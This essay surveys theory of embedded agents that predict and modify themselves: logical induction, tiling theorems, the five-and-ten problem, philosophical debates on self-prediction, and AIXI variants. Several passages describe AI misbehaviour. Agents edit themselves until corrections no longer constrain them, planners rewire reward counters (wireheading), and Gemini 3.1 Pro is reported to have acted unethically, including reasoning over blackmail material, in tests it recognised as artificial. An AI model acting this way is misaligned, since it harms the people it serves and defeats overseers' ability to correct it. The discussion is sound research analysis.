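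A record may also be a poor guide to what happens after the next change. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) studies agents that can modify their own harness, the software that turns a language model into an agent. It includes a proof that no measurements at the first update can guarantee later improvement if the updates are unrestricted. The proof constructs two cases with the same starting agent, the same tests and the same first update, so the first round of test results is identical. In both, that update raises the agent from one success in four tasks to two. The next update raises it to three in one case, while in the other no later update ever helps.

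*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes the related danger that an agent may edit itself until people can no longer correct it. The edits can enlarge its hypothesis class so much that a limited number of corrections no longer generalises to new situations. Suppose an agent is choosing among about a million rules of conduct, and each correction eliminates half of those that remain. Twenty corrections are enough to identify one rule. If the agent then rewrites itself to represent a trillion rules, the same twenty corrections leave about a million candidates, which may require different actions in the next case.

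These limits apply equally to a stranger's software. A bank that updates its payment system can't rely entirely on the old version's record either. In this respect, self-modification is an ordinary problem of predicting something that has changed. On his page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Abram Demski adds that intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns. That makes a good record weaker evidence about any agent, including oneself.

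### What a logical inductor expects of its later beliefs

Logical induction, a market-based method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, shows how much trust is possible without proof. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the market's theorem-prover uses ordinary arithmetic, the market will over time assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that arithmetic contains no contradiction with a short proof. Here "short" means at most f(n) symbols on day n, where f can be any computable function, however fast it grows.

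The price of the statement that arithmetic contains no contradiction settles strictly between zero and a dollar, so the market doesn't become certain of it. The market does learn from experience to give a high price to the claim that each finite batch of proofs is free of contradictions, but by Gödel's theorem it can't prove the general statement. A program that assumed consistency until someone found a contradiction would do as well on finite batches. But the market also learns to give a low price to the claim that an inconsistent theory is consistent, long before anyone could find the contradiction.

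Today's price for a share also comes to equal the market's forecast, on average, of tomorrow's price. If a share cost 60 cents and the forecast for tomorrow were 70, traders could profit by buying now, and their orders would raise today's price. A stronger result is called self-trust. Suppose today's prices imply a 40 per cent chance that the price for some statement will be above 90 cents next month. A share that pays a dollar only if this happens and the statement is true should then cost at least about 36 cents today, which is 90 per cent of 40. Today's prices can therefore rely on a possible later price before the reasons for it are known.

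The condition "above 90 cents" has to be slightly blurred, so that prices just over the line count only in part. This is because of self-referential paradoxes such as "this statement's price at noon will be below 80 cents". If the noon price were known to be 80 cents or more, the statement would be known to be false, and the market would have to price it below its own noon price. Blurring the line avoids this contradiction.

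In another way, being the same reasoner makes trust easier. A later market has all the information that today's market has and has had more time to compute, whereas a stranger may lack information that the agent has. An agent that expects to forget something loses this advantage, because its later opinion may be less informed than its present one. Like the market's other guarantees, self-trust holds only in the long run.

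### From beliefs to actions

An agent also has to trust what it will do with its later beliefs, and the theorems about the market don't cover this. An agent can check its rain forecasts every day, but it never observes the results of a self-rewrite it doesn't make, so its beliefs about that rewrite can stay wrong indefinitely.

*Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited result for agents that act on a logical inductor's beliefs. Under certain assumptions, the agent learns to expect its own next few choices to be at least as good as those of any rival procedure. But the agent must be able to work out the rival's choices quickly in advance, and those choices can't depend on the agent's own future prices. The result therefore leaves out the successors that matter most, which are too clever to simulate. It also covers only a fixed number of steps, because the proof builds up trust one step at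 a time and small doubts at each step can add up to a large one over a long plan.

A set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, so they repeat from one version of the agent to the next like tiles on a floor. Demski and colleagues (2025) prove tiling theorems for agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. Their main theorem gives conditions under which such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

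Suppose an agent can rewire itself on Monday so that on Tuesday it will take the northern road, worth 10 points, instead of the southern road, worth 6. If it is certain to take the northern road anyway, it gains nothing by rewiring. But if it expects a 20 per cent chance of taking the southern road, leaving itself alone is worth only 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 points, so it will prefer to rewire.

The theorem needs strong assumptions to exclude the second case. Rewards and punishments must depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. Each modification can change only one future response. The agent must know its own decision rule in the abstract, though not the choices the rule will produce. It must also expect its separate choices to fit together, which isn't guaranteed.

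Demski and colleagues illustrate this last problem with an agent that has to press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. Pressing green both times pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and pressing different buttons pays nothing. If the agent gives a probability q that its other press is green, then green is worth 10q dollars and red is worth 5(1 − q), so it should press red whenever q is less than one third. An agent that expects to press red therefore has good reason to do so, and its forecast comes true. Like the bank run, this case has more than one self-fulfilling forecast. An agent that expects to press red would gain from rewriting itself to press green both times.

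The paper's strongest assumption, "Faith in Joint Argmax", requires the agent to estimate the value of its best future choice at least as highly as if it already knew which choice that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle. They also call the restrictions on self-modification severe. The theorem describes an agent that trusts itself by reasoning about its decision rule rather than by listing its actions, but it assumes much of the confidence that a theory of self-trust should explain.

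The 2025 theorem assumes that self-modifications are a separate class of actions that always work as intended. But any action might damage the agent, as when a robot walks down an icy path. Demski's January 2026 status report, *Understanding Trust Project Update*, describes a second paper that allows for this by giving every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski calls the second paper an incremental improvement. In *Coherent Care*, Demski was still trying to narrow a long list of ideas to an achievable next theorem.

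*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces perfect knowledge of the best choice's value with an estimate that can be too low by some amount ε. The error doesn't grow through the proof, so the agent's preference for modifying itself is at most ε. With suitable learning, and some further assumptions about the agent's choices or how thoroughly it explores, the average error shrinks to zero. Occasional large errors are still possible. An agent that made a serious mistake in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have made 1,000 of them by round one million, and the mistakes would never stop even though their average rate would be only 0.1 per cent and still falling. An agent playing a long series of low-stakes games might tolerate this, but a single bad rewrite could remove the goals or safeguards that the theorem was meant to preserve.

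### When the planner and the world model pull apart

The forum writer lsusr argues in *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis* that an agent's parts can also conflict. The *orthogonality thesis*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom states it, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. lsusr accepts it for agents that play chess, because the board doesn't contain the agent. But an agent that tries to change the physical world has to model that world accurately, and a powerful agent is itself an important part of it.

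lsusr argues that such an agent contains two processes with different aims: a model-updater, which changes the world model to match the world, and a planner, which changes the world to match the goal. Either can corrupt the other. Because the planner acts on the model's predictions, a sufficiently capable model could make false predictions that lead the planner to make them come true. A sufficiently capable planner could tamper with the model or its sensors until the goal appeared to be achieved, which is wireheading. lsusr concludes that a powerful agent's goal must include an instruction not to break its world model, and that this limits which goals a highly intelligent agent can have.

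One commenter replied that the agent doesn't need a separate goal of accuracy. An agent that wants to do something difficult needs a good model of the things that affect its success, so it has a reason to keep the model accurate whatever its final goal. The commenter conceded that the agent must already have a good enough model to see this. With that qualification, the reply answers lsusr's claim about goals, because if nearly every goal gives an agent a reason to protect its model, designers don't have to restrict the goal.

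Another reply was that the agent can score plans using its present, uncorrupted model. Suppose an agent that makes paperclips can either run the factory or rewire its paperclip counter.

| Plan | Real paperclips, as the present model predicts | Counter reading, as the present model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Run the factory | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rewire the counter | 0 | 1,000,000 |

An agent whose goal is a high reading will rewire the counter, while one whose goal is real paperclips will run the factory, because its present model correctly predicts that rewiring the counter will produce none. Both agents can be equally intelligent and have the same accurate model of themselves, so greater intelligence doesn't by itself lead to wireheading. The commenter added that an agent which rewires the counter has achieved the goal it was given, though not the one its designers intended. Soares and Fallenstein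 similarly argue that agents such as AIXI, which maximise a reward defined by their own observations, are likely to seize control of those observations instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

The replacement test supports this diagnosis. A hospital manager whose bonus depends on reported waiting times can falsify the records of a department run by someone else. The manager needs access to the measurement and a reward that depends on it, but doesn't need to be the one measured. Embedded agents are especially prone to this problem because their sensors and memory are physical objects within their reach.

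The second reply leaves two difficulties. First, the present model has to represent paperclips separately from counter readings, and if the two always agreed in training, nothing in the data forced it to do so. Second, the agent has to learn, so it can't keep scoring plans with its present model forever. When a plan would change the model, the agent has to judge whether the change is an improvement or damage, often before it can know what the new model will predict. The tiling theorems address this same problem of trusting a later reasoner.

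Neither reply addresses a world model that misleads its planner. Another commenter objected that this would require an absurd design, a world model with its own planner that generated falsehoods to manipulate the main one. But Kosoy's learner came to predict B every time, a self-fulfilling forecast, without containing a planner. The danger lsusr describes is therefore real if training rewards the model for forecasts that influence what happens next, but not if developers train it only on a fixed record of past events.

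## Predicting a choice while making it

On Sunday, the person planning their week can predict their Thursday evening much as they would predict a brother's. On Thursday evening, they have to choose what to do. A meteorologist who becomes certain of rain has finished the job, but if the planner becomes certain of staying on the sofa while still supposed to be deciding, there seems to be nothing left to decide. Choosing also raises the problem of Wentworth's dropped apple, because the planner has to compare writing with staying on the sofa but will do only one of them.

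### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go with an agent that may take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The agent and its world are both short programs, and each can refer to the other's text by the quine trick. The world pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent follows three instructions:

1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "If I take the 5, I get x dollars, and if I take the 10, I get y dollars", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
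2. On finding a proof in which x is larger than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

This looks safe, because the 10 obviously pays more. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5.

The reason lies in how logic treats the word "if". A statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as false only when A is true and B is false. "If Paris is in Italy, then pigs can fly" is therefore true, simply because Paris is not in Italy. Now let P be the statement "If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0." The argument runs as follows:

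1. Suppose that P has a proof within reach of the agent's search.
2. The agent finds it. Since 5 is more than 0, the second instruction makes the agent take the 5.
3. The world pays 5 dollars, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half of P is true as well, in the same way as the statement about Paris.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove this much.
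6. By Löb's theorem, which also stopped the floodgate program from trusting its successor, P therefore has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.

The agent uses self-knowledge at step 2, where it reasons from its own code to its action. Alexei, who plays his video game from outside, could never take that step because he treats his button presses as free inputs. Everything the agent has proved is true, including "if it takes the 10, it gets 0". But that statement is true only because the agent does not take the 10, so it doesn't show what *would* happen if the agent did. Demski and Garrabrant call such misleading conditionals spurious counterfactuals. More thinking does not correct the error, because the agent's conclusion leads it to take the action that makes the conclusion true.

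They admit that the example is slightly unfair, since this agent takes the 5 whenever it finds a suitable proof and the 10 only by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about the payoffs, shortest first, and take the bill that the proof showed to be better. In this simple world it would take the 10, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs are short too, and they get barely longer when the world becomes harder to analyse. If the world ran a long calculation before paying out the same amounts, the shortest proof would be a spurious one that skips the calculation.

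Demski and Garrabrant do not expect intelligent machines to have trouble choosing a ten-dollar bill over a five, and people certainly have no trouble with it. Someone who knows they will take the 10 may think, absurdly, "I'd have to be blind to take the 5", and still choose correctly. The puzzle matters to Demski and Garrabrant because no one can explain what people are doing right.

### Three attempted repairs

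The agent's mistake may have been certainty, which also causes trouble for agents that use probability instead of proof. Such an agent usually calculates the value of an act by averaging over the cases in which it performs the act, which requires dividing by the probability that it does. If the agent is certain it won't perform the act, that probability is zero, and the value is undefined because the calculation is zero divided by zero.

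If the agent is slightly unsure what it will do, the division becomes possible, but the answer can still be wrong. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path earns 5 points and the right path would earn a healthy agent 10, while a damaged agent usually crashes and scores 1 on average. The agent looks at the cases in which it goes right, finds an average of 1, and goes left. That average is low because of the damage, which going right would indicate but not cause. Doubt doesn't remove the logical version of the problem either, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the same bad proof on the assumption that it does.

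Another fix is to have the agent occasionally act at random, a method called *epsilon-exploration*. If it faces the two bills 10,000 times and picks at random in 1% of rounds, it will take the 10 about 50 times at random and see that doing so pays. The agent must be unable to predict which rounds are random, or it can treat them as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. This works for low-stakes decisions that come up often, but not for a choice the agent makes only once.

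Even after much practice, the agent learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The agent might get away with a rare, random theft because the interviewer can't predict it or doesn't think a single theft is worth punishing. If the agent concluded that stealing is worthwhile and made it a policy, the interviewer would see this in its code and not hire it.

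The third repair is a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and one node stands for the agent's own output. To evaluate taking the 10, the agent deletes the arrows leading into that node, sets it to "10" and follows the arrows leading out. The agent's knowledge of its own code now applies only to how the node normally gets its value, so it can't distort the forecast. For the same reason, the agent no longer infers a cosmic ray from the action. This method gives the right answer in both examples and is close to the causal map Wentworth asked for, on which the agent can find its own computations.

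When people state the five-and-ten problem, they describe a world with an agent-shaped hole and then try out different agents in it. Demski and Garrabrant think that cutting the hole, which means separating the agent from the rest of the world, is most of the work. An agent inside the world has to do this without being able to observe how the world depends on its choice. There may also be more than one way to make the separation. Suppose two robots run the same code, and each can either keep $1 or give the other $10. If the decision node in a diagram of this problem stands for one robot's body, keeping the dollar leaves that robot $1 better off whatever the other does, and both robots end up with $1. If the node stands for the computation they share, giving is better and both end up with $10. The agent can get an answer from either diagram, but neither shows which one it should use.

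### Odds on one's own decision

Some philosophers go further and conclude that agents should assign no probabilities to the options they are choosing among. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this in 1977, and Isaac Levi gave the view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction".

White illustrates Spohn's reason with an everyday example in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*. You are deciding whether to get up, and you think you will probably stay in bed. That prediction is not an argument for staying or for getting up. If it persuaded you to get up, you would no longer think you were likely to stay, and the argument would be gone. Where each option leads and how much you would like the result are what matter to the decision.

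Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from betting. Suppose you prefer red wine to white, the choice is yours, and someone offers a bet that pays 10 dollars if you choose red. Any price below 10 dollars is worth paying, since you can then choose red and make a profit. If betting prices measure confidence, you must be certain of choosing red. But then white is no longer a serious possibility for you, and the rules of rational choice have no option left to rule out. Levi keeps the rules by giving up probabilities for the options you are deciding between. He says these probabilities would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, though he doesn't say that having them is contradictory.

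Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that it is a mistake to measure confidence by bets that interfere with their own outcome. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident with a million dollars riding on it. Being certain of choosing red doesn't make anyone unable to choose white. A person who is sure of choosing rationally may still be uncertain what they will choose while they work out which option is rational. Someone who has agonised for weeks over two job offers would naturally think they had become likelier to accept one if a dean added 10,000 dollars to it, even if they still hadn't decided.

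These replies seem enough to show that a chooser can have such probabilities. Hájek also thinks they can be useful, and cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who treats deliberation as a process of revising them. The agent starts with some probability for each option, works out which options look better than average given those probabilities, raises its probability for those and repeats. This matters for the agent from *Understanding Trust*, which must press a red or green button twice and forgets the first press. Green is the better press only if the other press has more than a one-in-three chance of being green. If the agent uses its own inclination as its estimate of that chance and starts at 50 per cent, green looks better and the estimate climbs towards 100. If it starts at 20 per cent, red looks better and the estimate falls to zero. The agent's probabilities for its own acts therefore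 determine the outcome, which Spohn's argument rules out. But Spohn is right about getting out of bed, where the payoffs don't depend on what you expect yourself to do.

Part of this dispute is about words. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend a core of Levi's thesis by comparing it with a familiar fact about belief. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you search your memory. If they ask whether you believe it now, you think about the weather rather than about yourself. Similarly, if they ask what you are about to do, you think about what to do. Elsewhere, Liu and Price argue that the philosopher James Joyce, who rejects Levi's thesis, accepts much the same point but differs over what to call a "belief", an "intention" or a "prediction".

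In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova compares two would-be marathon runners, a case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. One has kept about 30 per cent of past exercise resolutions. The other never gives up, but has to win a place in a lottery with a 30 per cent chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but sticking to the training is up to the first runner, while winning the lottery is not up to the second. The first runner would be wrong to treat the 30 per cent as a fixed fact, and doing so could cause the failure. Vavova still thinks such figures are useful. For example, a smoker who knows how many attempts to quit end in relapse can arrange support beforehand instead of relying on willpower.

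### Professor Procrastinate

Levi and Spohn's argument is about the choice an agent is making now. White points out that it does not apply to predictions about later choices, which are what most self-management is about. The standard test case is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). A graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If the professor declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. If the professor agrees but never writes the review, the student will get no offer. The professor could write it but would in fact keep putting it off.

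*Actualists* hold that the professor should decline, because of what would actually happen if the professor agreed. *Possibilists* hold that the professor should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing the professor could do. The professor could also compare expected values. If agreeing and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and agreeing but not writing it is worth 0, then agreeing has the higher expected value only when the chance of writing the review is above 60 per cent.

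Baker, in *Knowing Yourself—And Giving Up on Your Own Agency in the Process*, asks whether your own will is part of the situation you face, like the weather. Answering no can lead to disaster, as when a furious tennis player goes to the net to shake hands and punches his opponent. If he would do that, he had better stay away, even though he is free to behave. But if the answer is yes, people can use their vices as excuses. Baker adapts a story about an engineer who could save everyone in a power plant by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it, and she would choose to let go and run. She instead sounds the alarm and leaves, which saves half of them. It is hard to accept that she was justified in leaving on the grounds that she would otherwise have let everyone die. Baker concludes that ordinary morality is inconsistent because it is committed to both answers.

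*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who accept that the professor ought to say no to the review, and also ought to say yes and write it. Nobody can do both, but Jackson and Pargetter deny that this makes the professor's duties impossible to meet. The professor ought to say no because saying yes would not lead to a review. By saying yes and writing the review, the professor would make that prediction false and so remove the duty to say no, whereas a weather forecaster can't prevent a predicted storm by deciding that it won't happen.

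White's answer comes closest to how sensible people behave. Marušić calls predicting what you should be deciding an evasion. White replies that you can expect to abandon a resolution later while accepting that you will be responsible for abandoning it. Suppose it would be best to phone your mother on Mother's Day and be kind, but you can tell from past calls that you would say something cruel. You may send an email instead. By contrast, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's confidence sooner or later, so he decides to tell the secret now, while it will impress the popular crowd.

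You and Pierre both settle for second best because of predictions about yourselves, and both predictions may be accurate, but your reasons differ. You send the email to spare your mother's feelings, which is also the reason for the ideal phone call. Pierre wants to impress people, a reason he would have to set aside to be a loyal friend. White's rule is that a predicted failing can justify a second-best act only through reasons that don't also count against the best one. By this rule, the professor may decline so that the student gets some comments rather than none, but a free weekend doesn't count in favour of declining.

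The rule restricts how people may use predictions about themselves, but not how they make them. A head of department deciding whether to assign the professor a review would consult the same record and reach the same odds, and no one would accuse the head of making excuses.

### Choosing as a kind of predicting

One way to deal with interference between prediction and choice is to treat them as the same thing. *a case for llms as self predictors* proposes that an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the agent believes it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action in this sense because believing it makes my arm move, whereas "The sun will rise" is not, since the sun rises whatever I believe. A goal is then something the agent expects to result from its actions, such as "I will be hydrated", so the agent needs no separate scale of preferences.

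The essay uses this to explain why Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes behaved unethically in tests it had recognised as artificial. On this account, the model was continuing the scenario in the way that seemed most coherent. In one test that gave it blackmail material, its reasoning included "This perfectly fits the scenario."

As the essay acknowledges, the simple definition doesn't distinguish actions from their consequences. If I believe that I will be hydrated, I will probably drink, so this belief also makes itself more likely to come true. But being hydrated is a result of drinking, not an action. The proposed solution is to count as actions only the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that captures everything the predictor has learned about how its beliefs move its body. If we already know that I believe I am grabbing the glass, learning that I also expect to be hydrated doesn't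 help us predict what my arm will do. So of these two beliefs, only the one about grabbing counts as an action.

This fix depends on knowing in advance which statements are about the body that carries out the beliefs. The causal model needed the same boundary between agent and world, and the proposal assumes that boundary rather than providing a way to find it. The proposal also does not easily explain why an agent would take the 10. "I take the 5" and "I take the 10" are both self-fulfilling, just as a run on the bank and no run were both correct forecasts, so an agent that only wanted to predict correctly would have no reason to prefer one. The essay sketches an answer in which agents have built-in biases towards some beliefs. For example, a future Olympian may believe "I will win a medal" so firmly that beliefs about diet and training adjust to fit it. The bias takes the place of a preference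 in other theories.

### When the choice is someone else's

An agent choosing for itself considers acts that never happen, but so does a historian who asks what would have happened if a general had retreated. The historian can make the same mistakes, but they don't change the battle. In the replacement test for the five-and-ten problem, an observer as capable as the agent studies the agent's code and can also prove that if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0. This proof does the observer no harm, because nothing the observer does depends on it. The problem returns if the observer runs the same search to advise a client who always obeys, because the adviser's proof then determines the act it is about. The spurious proof therefore causes harm only when it controls the act, and an agent can have that kind of control over someone else's act.

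Only the person who faces a choice can settle it by making up their mind, and a better model of them would not give anyone else that ability. A parent who gives orders or a manager who holds back a bonus is choosing their own act and predicting how someone else will respond. Hájek imagines someone who knows all about the decisions that two people face, and knows that they are one of the two, but not which. They can put odds on both choices using the same kind of evidence. Finding out which person they are need not make either forecast less accurate, but they can now overturn one of them by choosing differently.

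## Universal learners that include themselves in the model

Hájek's onlooker knows everything about two people's decisions except which of the two is "me". In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every program that could be its environment, can never learn a fact of that kind. According to Bensinger, AIXI can consider every hypothesis about what the world contains, but not every hypothesis about where in the world it is.

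If this is right, it counts against the ordinary-case view. A shortage of memory or computing time can explain why a real agent predicts itself badly, but AIXI has unlimited amounts of both. If agents learn about themselves in the same way as they learn about everything else, AIXI should learn about itself easily.

### The anvil

Suppose AIXI controls a robot that has found an anvil. It has watched anvils crush boxes and other robots, so it can predict that if it drops this one on its own head, the camera will go dark and the arms will stop moving. Bensinger claims that AIXI can't represent the end of its own decision-making. Its formula assumes that the same calculation, applied to a complete memory of the past, will choose every later action. Its hypotheses are programs that take those actions as input and return *percepts* (observations and rewards). Such a program can represent the camera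 going dark, but not the end of the process that chooses the actions. Bensinger calls this separation between mind and world Cartesian.

It is hard to say what AIXI would expect instead. For example, if grit had blurred its camera lens in the past, it might predict that smashing the camera would improve the view.

Most of the post is a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI who keeps suggesting fixes. One is to punish the robot slightly whenever it lifts an anvil or goes near a cliff. Bensinger replies that this teaches the robot to fear whatever its trainers notice, which may not be what is dangerous. The robot may also see a hand move towards the punishment button each time and conclude that cliffs are harmless when nobody is around.

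Xia also suggests adding programs that stop, to represent death. But AIXI favours short programs, and Bensinger argues that a program needs an extra rule to stop after reproducing everything the robot has seen, which makes it longer than one that carries on.

Readers disputed this last argument for years. Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI with its inventor, Marcus Hutter, commented that AIXI already considers histories that end, because some programs get stuck in a loop and never produce another percept. A commenter called Cyan thought that short programs would tend to predict death, because a program that simulates the physical world already computes what happens to crushed objects and would need an extra rule to exempt one computer. Another commenter, itaibn0, answered that every program to which AIXI gives much weight already treats that computer as special, because the program has to match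 the percepts that arrive there. Nobody showed which program is shorter, and the answer probably depends on the programming language and the robot's history.

The robot may not need a concept of death, though. A commenter called V_V pointed out that in some of AIXI's hypotheses, the world ignores everything AIXI does after a certain action. If low rewards follow, AIXI has a reason to avoid that action. itaibn0 imagined AIXI running on several linked machines in different cities. After losing one or two, it would learn that losing a machine means it can no longer see or act in that city. Wyeth reports that Hutter thinks the anvil problem won't matter in practice. An agent with a camera sees its own hand at work and so forms a model of its body, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

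Bensinger accepted that the criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a concept of death and eventually acquires one. The replies make it plausible that AIXI could at least learn to avoid anvils, since lesser injuries give plenty of warning. The replies are less convincing about damage that changes an agent's choices instead of ending them. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI assumes that it will behave properly, so it keeps going back into a room and planning to do so, however often it has misbehaved there.

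If a second robot did the cleaning, AIXI would learn after a few accidents to keep it out of those rooms. The problem therefore disappears in the replacement test, as it did for the robot whose lever locked its own controls. The natural fix is again to let the agent predict its own actions.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI can't reliably predict its own actions because none of its hypotheses fits them. The usual explanation is that its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not. This explanation holds for AIXI but not for Solomonoff induction, the method it uses for prediction. Solomonoff's mixture is uncomputable, but as Meulemans and colleagues note, it belongs to its own hypothesis class. The standard class includes every probability rule, computable or not, that a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never fall. A computer can approximate the mixture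 in this way by running more and more programs and adding the weight of each one whose output matches the data.

To choose an action using the mixture, an agent has to know which action has the higher expected reward. This depends on the probability of the next percept, which is one rising estimate divided by another, so it can fall as well as rise. Suppose that after a billion steps of calculation the estimated rewards are 0.70 for going left and 0.69 for going right. The estimate for right may later overtake the one for left and then fall behind again, and there may be no stage at which the agent can be sure that the order is final. No program can approximate AIXI's choices in the way the class requires, so the class contains no world with AIXI in it.

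The same problem arises whether AIXI is predicting its own choices or those of another AIXI. A world that contains a second AIXI is also missing from AIXI's model class, so AIXI has no guarantee of learning to predict it. Adding the missing worlds one at a time doesn't help, because each addition can change what the agents do. The class has to include, from the start, worlds containing agents that use that same class to learn.

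### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. The most famous one determines whether a given program will eventually stop. It can't do this for programs that consult it, so handling those programs takes a second oracle, handling programs that consult the second takes a third, and so on. A *reflective oracle* avoids this series by answering questions about programs that use the same oracle. A typical question is "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than 0.8?"

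A program can be designed to contradict the oracle. It obtains its own text by Kleene's theorem, queries the oracle with that question about itself, and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If its probability of outputting 1 were above 0.8, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If the probability were below 0.8, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictions, so the probability must be exactly 0.8, where the definition allows the oracle to answer at random. The oracle answers no 80 per cent of the time, so the program outputs 1 with a probability of 0.8. For much the same reason, the price of a paradoxical statement in a logical inductor settled at 80 cents.

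Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. Researchers at MIRI then gave AIXI a reflective oracle and used all the programs that can call that oracle as its hypotheses. The oracle lets the agent compare two actions without waiting for its estimates to settle, so the agent's whole method of choosing is itself a program that uses the oracle. A world containing several such agents is therefore also one of these programs, and the agent gives it positive weight from the start.

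This agent, called *reflective AIXI*, therefore has a grain of truth about others like itself, so the classic theorem applies and its predictions converge on the true probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues also cite Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's result that agents in repeated games who have a grain of truth about one another come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

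The theorem requires all the agents, and the world they share, to use the same oracle. Under that condition, the agent learns in the ordinary way, with no special rule for itself or its twins. But the designers first had to use randomization to build a class of models that includes the agents using it. As with logical induction, self-modelling is a special problem when designers construct the learner, but ordinary prediction once it starts learning.

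### Treating actions as data

AIXI predicts its percepts and treats its actions as inputs from outside. A simpler repair, which needs no oracle, is to use a single universal distribution to predict both. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. According to their paper, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, researchers usually assumed that this approach would fail, but nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail.

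Joint AIXI learns about the world from its own actions. For example, suppose an agent initially gives equal weight to two possible universes. In the first, agents like it press a button 90 per cent of the time, and pressing brings a reward. In the second, they press it 10 per cent of the time, and pressing brings a shock. An agent that treats its presses as inputs puts the chance of a reward from pressing at 50 per cent. A joint learner puts it at 90 per cent, because a press is nine times as likely in the first universe as in the second. Choosing actions using such probabilities is a form of *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world.

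Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictor can fail even in an extremely simple world, where each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability the predictor assigns to the correct next percept keeps dropping below a fixed level less than 1, no matter how long it has been learning.

If the probability drops to 90 per cent 66 times, the predictor has given the actual series of percepts a total probability below 1/1,024. But if ordinary AIXI starts by giving the copying world a weight of 1/1,024, its total can never fall below that figure, because the copying world predicts every percept perfectly.

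The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and no computer could generate the harmful sequences. Wyeth and Hutter assume this worst case because joint AIXI's own actions aren't computable either, and they had no useful guarantee about those actions. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce a harmful sequence.

A small change, *normalizing* the universal distribution, removes this failure. The distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one, because some programs produce nothing more. For example, it might give 72 per cent to 1 and 8 per cent to 0, leaving 20 per cent for the record ending there. Normalizing divides that 20 per cent between the two symbols in proportion to their probabilities, which gives 90 and 10 per cent. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized joint predictor learns any environment that follows a fixed computable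 rule, whatever the actions are. Whether it also learns environments that involve chance is an open problem.

This second theorem also covers the copying world, so the original predictor must have failed there by assigning too much probability to the record ending, not by expecting the wrong percept. Bensinger worried that AIXI, a close relative of this predictor, would make the opposite error and never expect its experiences to stop.

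This failure doesn't depend on the actions being the predictor's own, although the paper's title refers to embeddedness failures. In the replacement test, where a stranger chooses the actions and the predictor only watches, the same sequences cause the same errors. Wyeth and Hutter adapted both theorems from earlier work motivated by supervised learning, in which a system learns to label examples. The labels may follow a simple rule even if the examples follow none. The negative result therefore concerns learning a simple pattern mixed with data that no hypothesis fits, which favours the ordinary-case view. It is still particularly relevant to an agent without an oracle, because the agent's own actions may be data that no hypothesis fits.

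### Learning what one will do

Meulemans and colleagues combine joint prediction with an oracle. Their agent's hypotheses are whole universes, each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Let h be the history so far, a the next action and e the percept that follows it. The agent's mixture of universes, ρ, then contains two models:

- the self-model, ρ(a | h), gives the probability of the next action given the history
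- the environment model, ρ(e | h, a), gives the probability of the next percept given the history and that action

In the button example, the agent's self-model initially gives pressing a 50 per cent chance. If the agent presses and gets a reward, it can rule out the universe with the shock. The agent also learns about itself from this percept from the environment, and its self-model then gives pressing a 90 per cent chance.

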